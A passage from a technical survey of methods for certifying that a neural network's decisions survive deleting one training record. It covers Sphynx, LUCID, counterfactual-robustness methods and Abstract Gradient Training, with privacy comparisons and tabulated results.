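| Adult 2×100 | 32,562 | 2,024 | 46.6 / 2.9 | 5.24 | 55.2% / 92.8% |
| Adult 4×50 | 32,562 | 1,464 | 52.4 / 2.4 | 0.33 | 58.2% / 92.2% |
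| Bank 2×50 | 31,649 | 2,364 | 41.0 / 3.1 | 2.73 | 80.1% / 93.9% |
| Bank 2×100 | 31,649 | 2,536 | 41.8 / 3.3 | 5.60 | 73.2% / 90.1% |
| Bank 4×50 | 31,649 | 1,996 | 49.4 / 3.1 | 1.30 | 74.8% / 90.5% |
| Credit 2×50 | 21,001 | 2,724 | 18.7 / 2.4 | 2.10 | 84.1% / 96.0% |
| Credit 2×100 | 21,001 | 2,234 | 19.2 / 2.0 | 3.60 | 67.2% / 90.6% |
| Credit 4×50 | 21,001 | 1,816 | 22.7 / 2.0 | 0.08 | 73.1% / 93.2% |

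On average, Sphynx cut training time by a factor of 13.6. Verification was about 17,000 times faster.

Reshef and colleagues checked Sphynx's answers against those from the whole family of networks. They picked 100 inputs per dataset for each of three kinds of neighbourhood: the input alone, all inputs within 0.05 of it in every feature, and all inputs that differ from it only in sex (or age, for Bank). The answers agreed on 93.3% of neighbourhoods. Most of the disagreements were the failed proofs mentioned earlier (5.5% of neighbourhoods). In the other 1.1%, Sphynx certified LDCP although some network in the family violated it, and this figure reached 9% for one combination of network and neighbourhood type. These percentages count all neighbourhoods, including those Sphynx did not certify, so more than 1.1% of the certificates were wrong.

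For networks this small, the lender may not need to predict the intervals. Reshef and colleagues' server, which had eight graphics processors, could train an Adult family in about six hours. The exact intervals would give a narrower box and no false certificates, and verification would still take about a second per neighbourhood. Sampling becomes worthwhile when training the whole family is impractical, but then nobody can check the predicted box against the family.

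### One network or the whole family

Under the assumptions of Reshef and colleagues' main theorem, the box contains an unseen network with probability $1-q$, here 0.9. All nine boxes met this target on average. But this guarantee for a randomly drawn network does not establish LDCP, which concerns every network in the family. The Adult 2×100 box, for example, contained 92.82% of its family, leaving about 2,300 of the 32,562 networks outside.

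When Sphynx certifies an applicant, the theorem supports only the claim that deleting a randomly chosen customer's record leaves the decision unchanged with probability at least 0.9, so some deletions could still change it. The claim also assumes that every customer is equally likely to request a deletion, but people with unusual records might ask more often.

To extend the promise to the whole family, the lender could split the error budget across the 30,000 or so unseen networks as well as across the weights. For 10,000 weights, this raises $\log(m/q)$ from 11.5 to 21.8, so this term of the interval's width would increase less than twofold. But each interval would then be allowed to miss with a probability of only about 3 in 10 billion, and the lender would be estimating that probability from some 2,000 observed values.

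No analysis of the sample can make up for a record that isn't in it. If only one customer's deletion would change the decision on an applicant, a sample of 2,024 omitted records has a 6% chance of including that customer. Raising that chance to 95% requires training 95% of the networks in the family.

### Why few certificates were wrong

False certificates are much rarer than one might expect with 4% to 10% of the family outside each box. A certificate is false only if a network outside the box mislabels some input in the neighbourhood that every network inside the box labels correctly. This is rare because the box also contains networks far worse than any that training produces.

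A retrained network can fall slightly outside the box in a few weights and still give every certified applicant the same decision. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 features, a proof over the box required a margin of 1. If one weight moved by 0.001, ten times its limit, the score would change by an extra 0.0009, which is tiny compared with that margin.

The spare margin helps much less if omitting a record leads training to a very different set of weights, so that most of them fall outside their intervals together. The low rate of false certificates was measured on small networks trained for a few hundred steps, and the theorem doesn't imply it. The rate could be much higher for deeper networks trained for longer, where tiny changes at the start can produce very different results.

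### What the assumptions carry

The theorem assumes that the observed values of each weight are independent draws from one distribution, that there are enough values to estimate that distribution, and that the distribution resembles the fitted density after the transformation. The first assumption is reasonable because Sphynx picks the omitted records at random and trains each network separately.

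Almost everything depends on the other two. With 10,000 weights, each interval may miss with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a sample of about 2,000 contains no direct evidence about events that rare. The interval limits come instead from the exponential tail of the Laplace bump. If the real tail is heavier, because a few records have an unusually large effect, the intervals will be too short. Reshef and colleagues concede in their proof that the transformation is not guaranteed to succeed, but argue that it works in practice.

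Their own measurements give some reason to doubt the stated error rate of fewer than 1 in 100,000 networks. Even one miss in a family of 32,562 exceeds that rate, yet 29% of the Adult 2×100 intervals missed at least one network. The rate could still hold as an average over many samples, but it doesn't hold for each interval the lender has.

The stopping rule cannot detect this problem. A round of 400 new networks has about a 1.2% chance of including one trained without a particular record, so the intervals can stop changing long before the sample includes networks trained without the records that matter most.

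Sphynx is therefore not sound for LDCP, even though its verifier is sound for the box.

### Sampling labels instead of weights

If a guarantee about one random deletion is enough, the lender can check the networks' labels instead of their weights. Suppose a share $p$ of the family would refuse an applicant. The chance that $K$ randomly chosen members all approve is at most $(1-p)^K$. If all 2,024 sampled members approve, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.15% of the family, or about 48 networks, would refuse. This guarantee is stronger than Sphynx's 0.9 and requires no assumption about how the weights are distributed. Sphynx is faster when a neighbourhood contains many inputs. Verifying such a neighbourhood separately in all 2,024 networks would take about 20 minutes for Adult 2×100, compared with 0.72 seconds for the box.

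*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) samples labels in this way. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused loan applicant what to change to be approved, and it fails if the lender retrains its model and still refuses her after the change. The paper's method, BetaRCE, trains 32 networks that differ in random seed, architecture or a random resampling of the data. It uses their labels to estimate, with a stated confidence, the share of all such networks that would approve the changed application. It can claim a share of at least 90% with 95% confidence only if all 32 approve.

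The probability refers to a network drawn from the distribution of retraining runs that the user specified. In one test on new networks, with resampled data from a credit dataset called HELOC, only 88% approved, below the 90% target. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the confidence level, which allows for occasional errors. Another possible cause is that BetaRCE searches many candidate explanations. If it tests them on the same 32 stored networks, a candidate can pass by luck.

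*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) uses probability in a different sense. It proves that deciding whether any two networks in a weight box classify one input differently is NP-complete, which makes a fast exact method for large networks unlikely. Its alternative, APΔS, draws 1,378 weight settings at random from a box around the current network. If all the resulting networks classify the input as approved, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of the networks in the box do too, since $0.995^{1378}\approx0.001$.

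That is a statement about volume, but training doesn't pick points from the box at random. In the same linear example, random settings change the score by only about 0.006, so an applicant with a margin of 0.03 would almost certainly pass the sampled check. If deleting some record moved all the weights in the same direction, the check would miss it.

The box may also be too small. When Marzari and colleagues retrained on twice as much data, some weights moved much further than the assumed limit, by 0.27 instead of 0.11 on a diabetes dataset and by 1.28 instead of 0.05 on a credit dataset. This also invalidates the worst-case guarantee of *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which covers every network in a box but no others. Most of the explanations were still valid after retraining, including 94% of those from APΔS on the credit data.

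Some methods need no retrained networks, but they assume more. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) allows the weights to change arbitrarily, provided that predictions on realistic inputs change little. It uses the current network's behavior around the input to guarantee survival with high probability. Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, extend this kind of guarantee to a wider class of changes, and *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) takes a similar approach to fine-tuned language models. Assuming that predictions change little is close to circular for the lender, which wants to find out whether that is true after a deletion.

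It also matters whether a guarantee covers a particular network, every network or at least one. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lets the lender train $k$ networks and choose one that approves the applicant. If each approves with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one does with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p=0.9$ and $k=10$, at least one approval is nearly certain, but the probability that all ten approve is 35%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) guarantees that if the average of all equally accurate models is stable at an input, the average of a modest number of them will probably be stable there too. Neither result guarantees that every network in the lender's family agrees.

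## Which inputs get the same label from every leave-one-out network?

LDCP covers one chosen neighbourhood, so the lender needs a new proof for each applicant. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) covers all possible inputs at once. Its system, LUCID, computes a confidence threshold for each label. If the lender's network approves an applicant with confidence above the approval threshold, every network in the leave-one-out family approves her too.

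Confidence here means the gap between a label's score and the highest score of any other label. For a network $N$, an input $x$ and a label $c$,

$$C_N^c(x)=N(x)_c-\max_{c'\neq c}N(x)_{c'}$$

This is positive when $N$ gives $x$ the label $c$. Let $N$ be the network trained on all the data and $N_{-i}$ the one trained without record $i$. The threshold for $c$ is the highest confidence at which any leave-one-out network disagrees with $N$:

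$$\beta_c=\max\big\{C_N^c(x)\;:\;x\in[0,1]^d,\;C_{N_{-i}}^c(x)\le0\text{ for some }i\big\}$$

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call this threshold the individual differential privacy deterministic bound (iDP-DB). The scores are not probabilities, and multiplying the output layer by 10 would also multiply the threshold by 10. Whether a threshold of 2 is high or low therefore depends on the confidences the network usually produces.

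### Individual differential privacy

Like LDCP, LUCID is meant to protect the people in the training data from an outsider who sees only labels. The guarantee it aims for comes from Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Differential Privacy*. Soria-Comas and colleagues keep differential privacy's requirement only for pairs of datasets that include the dataset $D$ someone actually holds. A randomised mechanism $A$ is $\epsilon$-individually differentially private ($\epsilon$-iDP) if, for every dataset $D'$ that differs from $D$ in one record and every set $S$ of outputs,

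$$e^{-\epsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]\le\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

They illustrate the difference with a median. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 is 0 and stays 0 if any one value changes, so it reveals nothing about any one person and iDP allows its release without noise. For 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, a single change can turn the median into 1, so iDP requires noise. Differential privacy requires noise in both cases because its guarantee must hold for every dataset.

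Like the median, a network's label for $x$ can stay the same when one training record is deleted. If every $N_{-i}$ gives $x the same label as $N$, no single deletion affects the label, and the lender can release it with $\epsilon=0$. This condition is equivalent to LDCP for a neighbourhood that contains only $x$. LUCID adds noise to every label whose confidence is at or below the threshold, which covers all the inputs that the networks label differently and many that they label the same.

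In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's example, two labels have thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01. An input with scores (0.6, 0.4) gets the first label with confidence 0.2, which is above 0.05, so LUCID returns the label unchanged. Scores of (0.52, 0.48) give a confidence of only 0.04, so LUCID passes the input to its noise mechanism. Scores of (0.48, 0.52) give the second label with the same confidence, but LUCID returns it unchanged because 0.04 is above that label's threshold of 0.01.

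The noise mechanism picks a label at random, giving the network's own label a weight of $e^{\epsilon/2}$ and every other label a weight of 1. With two labels, it returns the network's own label 62% of the time for $\epsilon=1$, 52.5% for $\epsilon=0.2$ and 50% for $\epsilon=0$. LUCID stores each noisy label and returns it again whenever the same input is submitted. Otherwise an outsider could submit an input many times and take the majority label.

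At $\epsilon=0$ this amounts to tossing a coin for every applicant near the decision boundary, which no lender could defend. But if the lender only wants to know whose decisions a deletion could change, it can leave out the noise and use the thresholds alone.

### One pair of networks at a time

For a single record $i$, finding the threshold is an optimisation problem over two networks that receive the same input:

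$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^d}\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_N^c(x)\ge\beta,\quad C_{N_{-i}}^c(x)\le0$$

The MILP constraints from the earlier encoding describe both networks, with one integer variable for each ReLU that can switch. If each network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, there are up to 200 such variables. The search is also harder than for LDCP because $x$ can be anywhere in the input space.

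The lender would have to solve this problem once for every record and take the largest answer. When Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried this on two networks, solving 32 problems in parallel, they completed fewer than 5% of the records in eight hours.

LUCID replaces $N_{-i}$ with a hyper-network that encloses a group of leave-one-out networks. It then solves one problem for the whole group, with no more integer variables than the problem for a single pair. LUCID trains every network in the family and takes the intervals from their actual weights, so its box, unlike Sphynx's, is guaranteed to contain every member. The box also contains other networks, but these can only raise the threshold, which may add unnecessary noise but never causes LUCID to miss a disagreement.

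### Splitting a loose group

The loan network from earlier shows how loose the threshold for a large group can be. Its inputs, income and debt, are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network approves when $w_1\times\text{income}-w_2\times\text{debt}+0.5$ is at least zero, and this sum is also its confidence in approval. Training on all the data gives $w_1=w_2=1$. Suppose there are four records, and leaving out each one in turn gives four networks, whose two weights both equal 1 in the first, 1.1 in the second, 2 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth.

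If both weights equal $w$, the retrained network refuses when income minus debt falls below $-0.5/w$. The original network's confidence at that point is $0.5-0.5/w$. The thresholds for the four networks are therefore 0, 0.045, 0.25 and 0.262, and the threshold for the family is the largest of these.

A box around all four networks lets each weight vary separately from 1 to 2.1. It contains a network with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2.1$, which refuses an applicant with income 1 and debt 0.72, although the original network approves her with confidence 0.78. The threshold for this box is 0.786, three times the threshold for the family.

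Now split the networks into two pairs:

| Group | Weight intervals | Threshold for the box | Highest true threshold in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four networks | [1, 2.1] | 0.786 | 0.262 |
| First pair | [1, 1.1] | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Second pair | [2, 2.1] | 0.3 | 0.262 |

The mixed networks in each small box resemble the real ones, so the thresholds fall. Splitting the second pair again leaves two single networks, whose thresholds of 0.25 and 0.262 are exact. The first pair can stay together because neither network in it can have a threshold above 0.1.

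This strategy is called branch and bound. LUCID starts with one box around the whole family and always splits the group with the highest threshold. It stops when that group is a single network, because no other group can then have a higher threshold. It splits a group by using k-means, a standard clustering method, to put networks with similar weights together. The highest threshold among the current groups is valid at every step, so the lender can stop the search early and accept some extra noise.

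In the toy example, this takes five problems for four networks, which saves no work. Splitting does save work in a four-network example from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen. The box around all four networks has a threshold of 0.55. Clustering separates one outlier, whose threshold is 0.52, from three similar networks, whose joint threshold is 0.21. The search then ends, after three problems. The savings are much greater when a group of several thousand networks never needs splitting.

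### Using the similarity of matching neurons

Even one of these problems can take hours, because the solver treats the two networks as almost unrelated and explores cases where a neuron's output is large in one and zero in the other. But each neuron in $N$ has a counterpart in the hyper-network with nearly the same weights and the same input. LUCID calculates how far apart the two neurons' outputs can be and adds these limits as linear constraints.

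For instance, suppose a neuron in $N$ computes $-x_1+x_2$, and its counterpart computes $-x_1+[1,1.1]\,x_2+[0,0.1]$. The difference is $[0,0.1]\,x_2+[0,0.1]$, which is at most 0.2 because $x_2$ is at most 1. Applying a ReLU to both values cannot increase the difference. In later layers, the calculation adds the differences carried forward from earlier neurons to those caused by the layer's own weights.

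The new constraints help the solver discard impossible combinations sooner. They do not exclude any network in the box, so the exact solution stays the same.

LUCID also replaces the exact ReLU of some neurons in the hyper-network with linear bounds, which need no whole-number variable. It does this when the outputs of two counterparts can differ by no more than a small amount (an interval of width 0.01 in the experiments). The relaxation loses less precision than it normally would, because the neuron's counterpart in $N$ keeps its exact encoding and the difference constraint limits how far the two outputs can differ. In the four-network example, relaxing one very similar neuron leaves the threshold of the group of three at 0.21. Relaxing a less similar one as well raises it to 0.24.

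Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran partial versions of LUCID, with a limit of eight hours per label, to measure what each technique contributes. These results are for a network that detects spam accounts on Twitter. It has two hidden layers of 50 neurons and is 89.7% accurate without any protection.

| Version | Thresholds for the two labels | Hours for each | Accuracy at $\epsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
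| One problem per record | none found | 8.00 / 8.00 | – |
| One hyper-network | 1.62 / 1.49 | 8.00 / 8.00 | 85.4% |
| With difference constraints | 1.22 / 1.20 | 0.18 / 0.38 | 87.5% |
| With constraints and relaxation | 1.25 / 1.26 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 87.3% |
| With constraints and splitting | 0.46 / 0.43 | 4.56 / 5.26 | 89.3% |
| All techniques | 0.51 / 0.46 | 1.16 / 2.81 | 89.3% |

The second version ran out of time, so its thresholds are only the best limits the solver had proved by then. The difference constraints made the search much faster, and splitting produced most of the improvement in the thresholds. Relaxation then greatly reduced the running time, with a small loss of precision. A convolutional network trained on the Adult census data showed the same pattern.

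### Thresholds and accuracy

The full evaluation covered 11 networks on four datasets: Cryptojacking (Crypto below), Twitter, Adult and Credit. Cryptojacking contains websites, some of which secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Inputs had 7 to 23 features and one of two labels. The last column gives results for a simpler method, which runs every input through all the networks in the family and adds noise only when they disagree.

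| Dataset and network | Training records | Thresholds | Hours, both labels | Accuracy, unprotected | LUCID, $\epsilon=0$ | All networks run, $\epsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto 2×50 | 2,800 | 1.78 / 2.95 | 0.2 | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Crypto 2×100 | 2,800 | 2.02 / 2.86 | 2.1 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Crypto 4×30 | 2,800 | 4.23 / 6.12 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Twitter 2×50 | 36,000 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 5.3 | 89.7% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
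| Twitter 2×100 | 36,000 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 10.4 | 89.6% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| Adult 2×50 | 32,561 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 5.9 | 83.1% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Adult 2×100 | 32,561 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 8.4 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Adult convolutional | 32,561 | 0.29 / 0.52 | 0.3 | 79.2% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Credit 2×50 | 24,000 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 12.3 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Credit 2×100 | 24,000 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 7.5 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
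| Credit convolutional | 24,000 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.5 | 80.8% | 79.9% | 80.9% |

(The Twitter 2×50 thresholds differ slightly from those in the previous table, presumably because they come from separate runs.)

At $\epsilon=0$, LUCID lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. Running all the networks lowers it by only 0.12 points, so most of LUCID's loss comes from inputs that fall below the threshold even though all the networks agree on them. A single threshold for each label only roughly identifies where the networks disagree.

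However, accuracy is a poor guide to how many people receive a random answer. The network is often little better than chance on inputs it is unsure about, so replacing those labels with coin tosses barely changes overall accuracy. For the convolutional network on Adult, the coin tosses even raised accuracy, so the network was wrong more than half the time on the inputs that LUCID randomised. For Crypto 4×30, accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Coin tosses are right half the time, so they can lower accuracy by at most half the share of inputs randomised, and LUCID must therefore have randomised at least 10% of the test inputs.

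Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reject the simpler method of running every network because it takes 25 seconds per input on average and requires storing them all. LUCID answers in well under a millisecond. That difference rules out the simpler method for a service that labels inputs in real time, but a loan decision can wait 25 seconds. Storage is also manageable, since a 2×50 network with 14 inputs has about 3,400 weights and biases, and 32,562 copies of it fit in half a gigabyte. A lender would do better to run all the networks, unless it wants a guarantee that holds for future applicants before they apply.

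### The comparison with differential privacy

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report an average accuracy loss of 1.2 points for LUCID with the relaxed settings $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\epsilon=1$, against 12.7 points for two differentially private training methods. One of these is DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients during training. The other, ALIBI, protects less than the whole network and can therefore add less noise. Neither can reach $\epsilon=0$, so they ran at 0.02 instead. The losses in percentage points were:

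| Method | Strictest setting | $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 1.4 ($\epsilon=0$) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| DP-SGD | 42.3 ($\epsilon=0.02$) | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| ALIBI | 28.6 ($\epsilon=0.02$) | 19.3 | 2.7 |

The 12.7 appears to be the average of the four baseline figures for $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\epsilon=1$. Those figures vary widely, and at $\epsilon=1$ ALIBI comes within 1.6 points of LUCID. Much of the gap also comes from three networks on which the baselines often did no better than guessing. Without them, DP-SGD loses about 4 points at both settings. On Adult, though, even DP-SGD's better results were only about 76.4%, roughly what one gets by predicting that everybody earns less than $50,000.

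More importantly, $\epsilon$ limits different things in each method. DP-SGD's guarantee covers the finished network, and nothing anyone later does with that network can weaken it, so the lender could publish the weights or answer a million queries without raising the total $\epsilon$. LUCID's $\epsilon$ applies to one query. Privacy losses add up, so ten different inputs below the threshold at $\epsilon=1$ can bring the total to 10. Storing old answers doesn't prevent this, because an outsider can change an input slightly and submit it as a new one. The relaxed settings are hardly worth using, because the total stays at zero only when $\epsilon=0$, and moving from there to $\epsilon=1$ gains just 0.3 points of accuracy.

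Differential privacy also protects groups. If one person's record can change the probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, then two people's records can change them by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon}$. This argument relies on an intermediate dataset, and Soria-Comas and colleagues point out that it fails for iDP, which adjusts the noise to each dataset separately. They consider group protection an extra that the original idea of differential privacy did not require. The gap matters to the lender because two customers may ask for deletion in the same week, and LUCID's thresholds cover only one deletion.

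LUCID's family is also narrower than the definition of iDP because it includes only networks trained with a record removed, not those trained with a record added or replaced. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect people who might have been in the dataset but weren't, only the customers who are in it.

The comparison doesn't favour LUCID in every respect. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe ALIBI as protecting the classifier's output, but its designers built it for label differential privacy, which protects the labels of training examples but not their features. LUCID, unlike ALIBI, provides a guarantee about features.

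### Training the whole family

LUCID needs every leave-one-out network before it can begin, but its reported running times evidently exclude the time spent training them. One partial version took less than three minutes per label on Adult, far too little time to train 32,562 networks. LUCID's networks were trained for 50 passes through the data, five times as many as Sphynx's. At the speed Reshef and colleagues reported, training them all for that long would take about 226 hours on one graphics processor, or 28 hours on the eight that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen had.

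Predicting the box from a sample, as Sphynx does, would avoid most of that computation. But the threshold would no longer be certain, and LUCID could not split the box properly, because it needs the individual networks' weights to form groups and determine when to stop.

LUCID's only assumption about training is that it is repeatable, which is why Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen assume a known random seed. If the lender's software shuffles the records differently or selects a new learning rate after a deletion, the family of leave-one-out networks already reflects this, though its threshold will probably be higher. The threshold doesn't apply to networks trained with another seed or with non-deterministic operations left on.

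They acknowledge that 200 hidden neurons may seem few by the standards of local robustness verification. But they point out that earlier work on these datasets used similar networks, and that their property is much harder to check because it covers every input and thousands of networks. Both points are fair, but neither makes the method practical for image classifiers, and earlier experiments suggest that larger networks may disagree too much for a threshold to be useful. If deleting a record alters as many predictions as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes did on CIFAR-10, some predictions will probably change at high confidence, and a single confident disagreement would raise the threshold for every input.

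### Publishing the threshold

The threshold depends on the training data, and often on a single record, since it is the maximum over all deletions. Suppose an outsider knows the training procedure and every customer's record but is unsure whether one particular customer is in the dataset. He can train the leave-one-out networks with and without that customer in the dataset and compute the threshold for each case. If the two thresholds are 0.51 and 0.47 and the lender publishes 0.51, he learns whether the customer is in the dataset. Differential privacy is meant to protect against even an outsider who knows this much. To publish the threshold safely, the lender would have to treat it as another query and add noise to it.

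Keeping secret which answers contain noise may not be enough, because an outsider can sometimes work it out. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022) use this to attack iDP mechanisms. Suppose 37 people in a dataset are over 60, and an outsider asks whether the number is more than 35, then 36, 37 and 38. No single change to the dataset can affect the answers for 35 and 38, so the mechanism returns them exactly. The answers for 36 and 37 need noise, and at a tiny $\epsilon$ the noise is large enough to be obvious, so the outsider concludes that the count is 37.

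Protivash and colleagues used questions of this kind to reconstruct a bank's dataset of 45,211 people with a total $\epsilon$ of about 0.0005. The attack took 5.4 million queries, compared with 5.2 million when there was no protection. Adding noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem if the amount of noise depends on the data, because repeated queries reveal that amount.

LUCID answers a much narrower kind of question, and nobody has shown that this attack works against it, but it has the same weakness. At $\epsilon=0$, inputs just below the threshold get a random mixture of labels, while those just above it all get the same label. An outsider can find where the mixture begins by submitting many similar inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's proof compares the answers for $D$ and $D'$ with the thresholds held fixed, but a lender with $D'$ would have computed different thresholds and randomised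 different inputs.

The definition of iDP allows this, and the same criticism applies to the definition. Protivash and colleagues prove that definitions of this type permit the release of whatever information about the data guided the choice of mechanism, however small $\epsilon$ is. If the choice is not allowed to depend on the data, the definition is equivalent to differential privacy.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen do not discuss publishing the threshold. The lender could reduce the leak by rounding the threshold up to one of a few values fixed in advance, which would hide most differences between neighbouring datasets. Rounding would still reveal a record whose removal changed the rounded threshold.

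## Can the weight intervals be computed from the training procedure itself?

Sphynx estimates its intervals from a sample of retrained networks, so it can miss the customer whose deletion changes the weights most. The lender can avoid sampling by working out what a deletion could do at each step of training. It trains once, as usual, but also keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every step, these limits must be wide enough to include any value that an allowed change to the data could have produced by then. After the last step, the limits form a box that contains every network in the family.

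Sosnin and colleagues call this method Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). The name refers to abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values.

### One step of training with intervals

All runs share the same initial weights, so every interval starts with zero width. Each training step then has four stages:

1. For each record in the batch, bound the network's output over all the weights in the current box, using interval propagation or the extended CROWN.
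2. Bound the record's gradient by running backpropagation on intervals.
3. Bound the average gradient of the batch over all allowed changes to the data.
4. Update the weight intervals.

If a weight lies in $[\theta_L,\theta_U]$ and its average gradient in $[g_L,g_U]$, its new interval is $[\theta_L-\alpha g_U,\;\theta_U-\alpha g_L]$. The largest gradient gives the lower limit because gradient descent subtracts the gradient.

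Backpropagation computes gradients by multiplying derivatives from the output back towards the inputs. For example, a network might have one hidden neuron, whose incoming weight $w$ lies in $[-0.1,0.3]$ and whose outgoing weight $v$ lies in $[0.9,1.1]$. For a record with input 1 and target 1, the pre-activation lies in $[-0.1,0.3]$, the neuron's output in $[0,0.3]$ and the network's output $f$ in $[0,0.33]$. With the loss $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$, the derivative with respect to $f$ is $f-1$, which lies in $[-1,-0.67]$. The gradient for $v$ is this derivative times the neuron's output, so it lies in $[-0.3,0]$.

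For $w$, the derivative is multiplied by $v$ and by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Here the neuron could be either, so the slope interval is $[0,1]$ and the gradient for $w$ lies in $[-1.1,0]$. This gradient interval is 1.1 wide, although the interval for $w$ itself was only 0.4 wide. The kink in the ReLU, which violates the smoothness assumption of stability theory, also widens these intervals.

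CROWN could also handle the backward pass, but Sosnin and colleagues found that plain intervals gave tighter results there. Linear bounds on softmax, the function that turns scores into class probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than the range from 0 to 1 that every probability lies in.

### Allowing for changed data

The third stage uses the perturbation model. For example, if a weight is 2, the step size is 0.1, and the four records in a batch have gradients of −1, 0, 1 and 4 for this weight, then the average gradient is 1 and ordinary training moves the weight to 1.9. If one record may be missing, the average is highest without the −1, at $(0+1+4)/3=1.667$, and lowest without the 4, at $(-1+0+1)/3=0$. The new weight therefore lies in $[1.833,2]$.

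For the general rules, let $b$ be the number of records in the batch, $n$ the number that may change, and $u_i$ the upper limit of record $i$'s gradient over the current box. For removal, the upper limit of the average gradient is the average of the $b-n$ largest $u_i$, assuming the lender divides by the number of records left in the batch.

Substitution is harder because a new record may contain anything. Suppose each record is a number $c$ with the loss $\tfrac12(w-c)^2$. The gradient is $w-c$, and the four gradients above come from $c=3,2,1$ and $-2$. Replacing one of these with $c=-1{,}000{,}000$ would move the weight by about 25,000 in a single step, and a more extreme record would move it further, so no finite interval can cover every possible substitution. AGT therefore clips each record's gradient to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, which limits how much a new record can contribute.

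Clipping changes the training procedure. With $\kappa=2$, the gradient of 4 becomes 2, and training moves the weight to 1.95 instead of 1.9. The resulting guarantee applies only to a lender that trains with the same clipping.

For bounded change, each record needs a second upper limit, $\tilde u_i$, which covers changes to its own features and label. In the table, the lower limits follow the same rules in reverse.

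| Perturbation model | Upper limit of average gradient | Average gradient in the example | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of one record | Average of the $b-n$ largest $u_i$ | [0, 1.667] | [1.833, 2] |
| Substitution of one record, with $\kappa=2$ | Sum of the $b-n$ largest clipped $u_i$, plus $n\kappa$, divided by $b$ | [−0.5, 1.25] | [1.875, 2.05] |
| Change of up to 0.5 in one record's $c$ | Sum of all $u_i$, plus the $n$ largest differences $\tilde u_i-u_i$, divided by $b$ | [0.875, 1.125] | [1.888, 1.913] |

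Sosnin and colleagues also compared perturbation models by training a logistic regression on 3,000 points. Substitution gave the loosest bounds. Removal gave the tightest, because its rule uses only the gradients of records actually in the batch.

### A second step

After one step with a possible removal, both ends of the interval $[1.833,2]$ belong to real training runs. Omitting $c=3$ gives 1.833 and omitting $c=-2$ gives 2. In a second step on the same records, the starting weight is an interval, so the gradients $w-c$ are intervals too:

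$$[-1.167,-1],\quad[-0.167,0],\quad[0.833,1],\quad[3.833,4]$$

The removal rule now puts the average gradient between −0.167 and 1.667, and the new weight between $1.833-0.167=1.667$ and $2+0.017=2.017$.

Running all five trainings gives final weights from 1.683 to 2, so the interval is slightly too wide. Its lower limit starts from a weight of 1.833 but subtracts a gradient computed at a weight of 2, and no run has both weights at once. The extra width is small after two steps, but it affects the interval at every later step.

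### What the guarantee covers

AGT's box is guaranteed to contain every network in the family if every run has the same initial weights, data order and hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. A deleted record must also leave a gap in its batch, as in the earlier discussion of training as a function. Sosnin and colleagues say that one can relax these assumptions, but that this requires more computation and gives looser bounds.

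The method doesn't require a convex or smooth loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, who use AGT to bound algorithmic stability on an observed dataset, require only that the computed weight intervals stay finite, which they can check once the run ends. Sosnin and colleagues note in their earlier paper on poisoning that the approach also works for optimisers other than plain gradient descent, including ones with momentum.

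Rounding is a small gap in the proof. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) present a closely related method in *FullCert* and acknowledge that their PyTorch-based software does not account for rounding errors, whose effect they expect to be negligible. That seems reasonable. A tiny change early in training can lead to a very different network, but the box already covers whatever later steps do to any weights inside it, so a run can escape only if the rounding error in one step exceeds the slack in that step's limits.

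Sosnin and colleagues report that training with AGT usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. A network that trains in five seconds, like those Sphynx used on the Adult data, should therefore need about ten. Training Sphynx's sample of networks took two to three hours. AGT's speed is useful only if the box it produces is narrow enough to prove anything.

### Why the intervals keep growing

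Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. Lorenz and colleagues point out that every training update is a subtraction, so a weight interval never shrinks during training.

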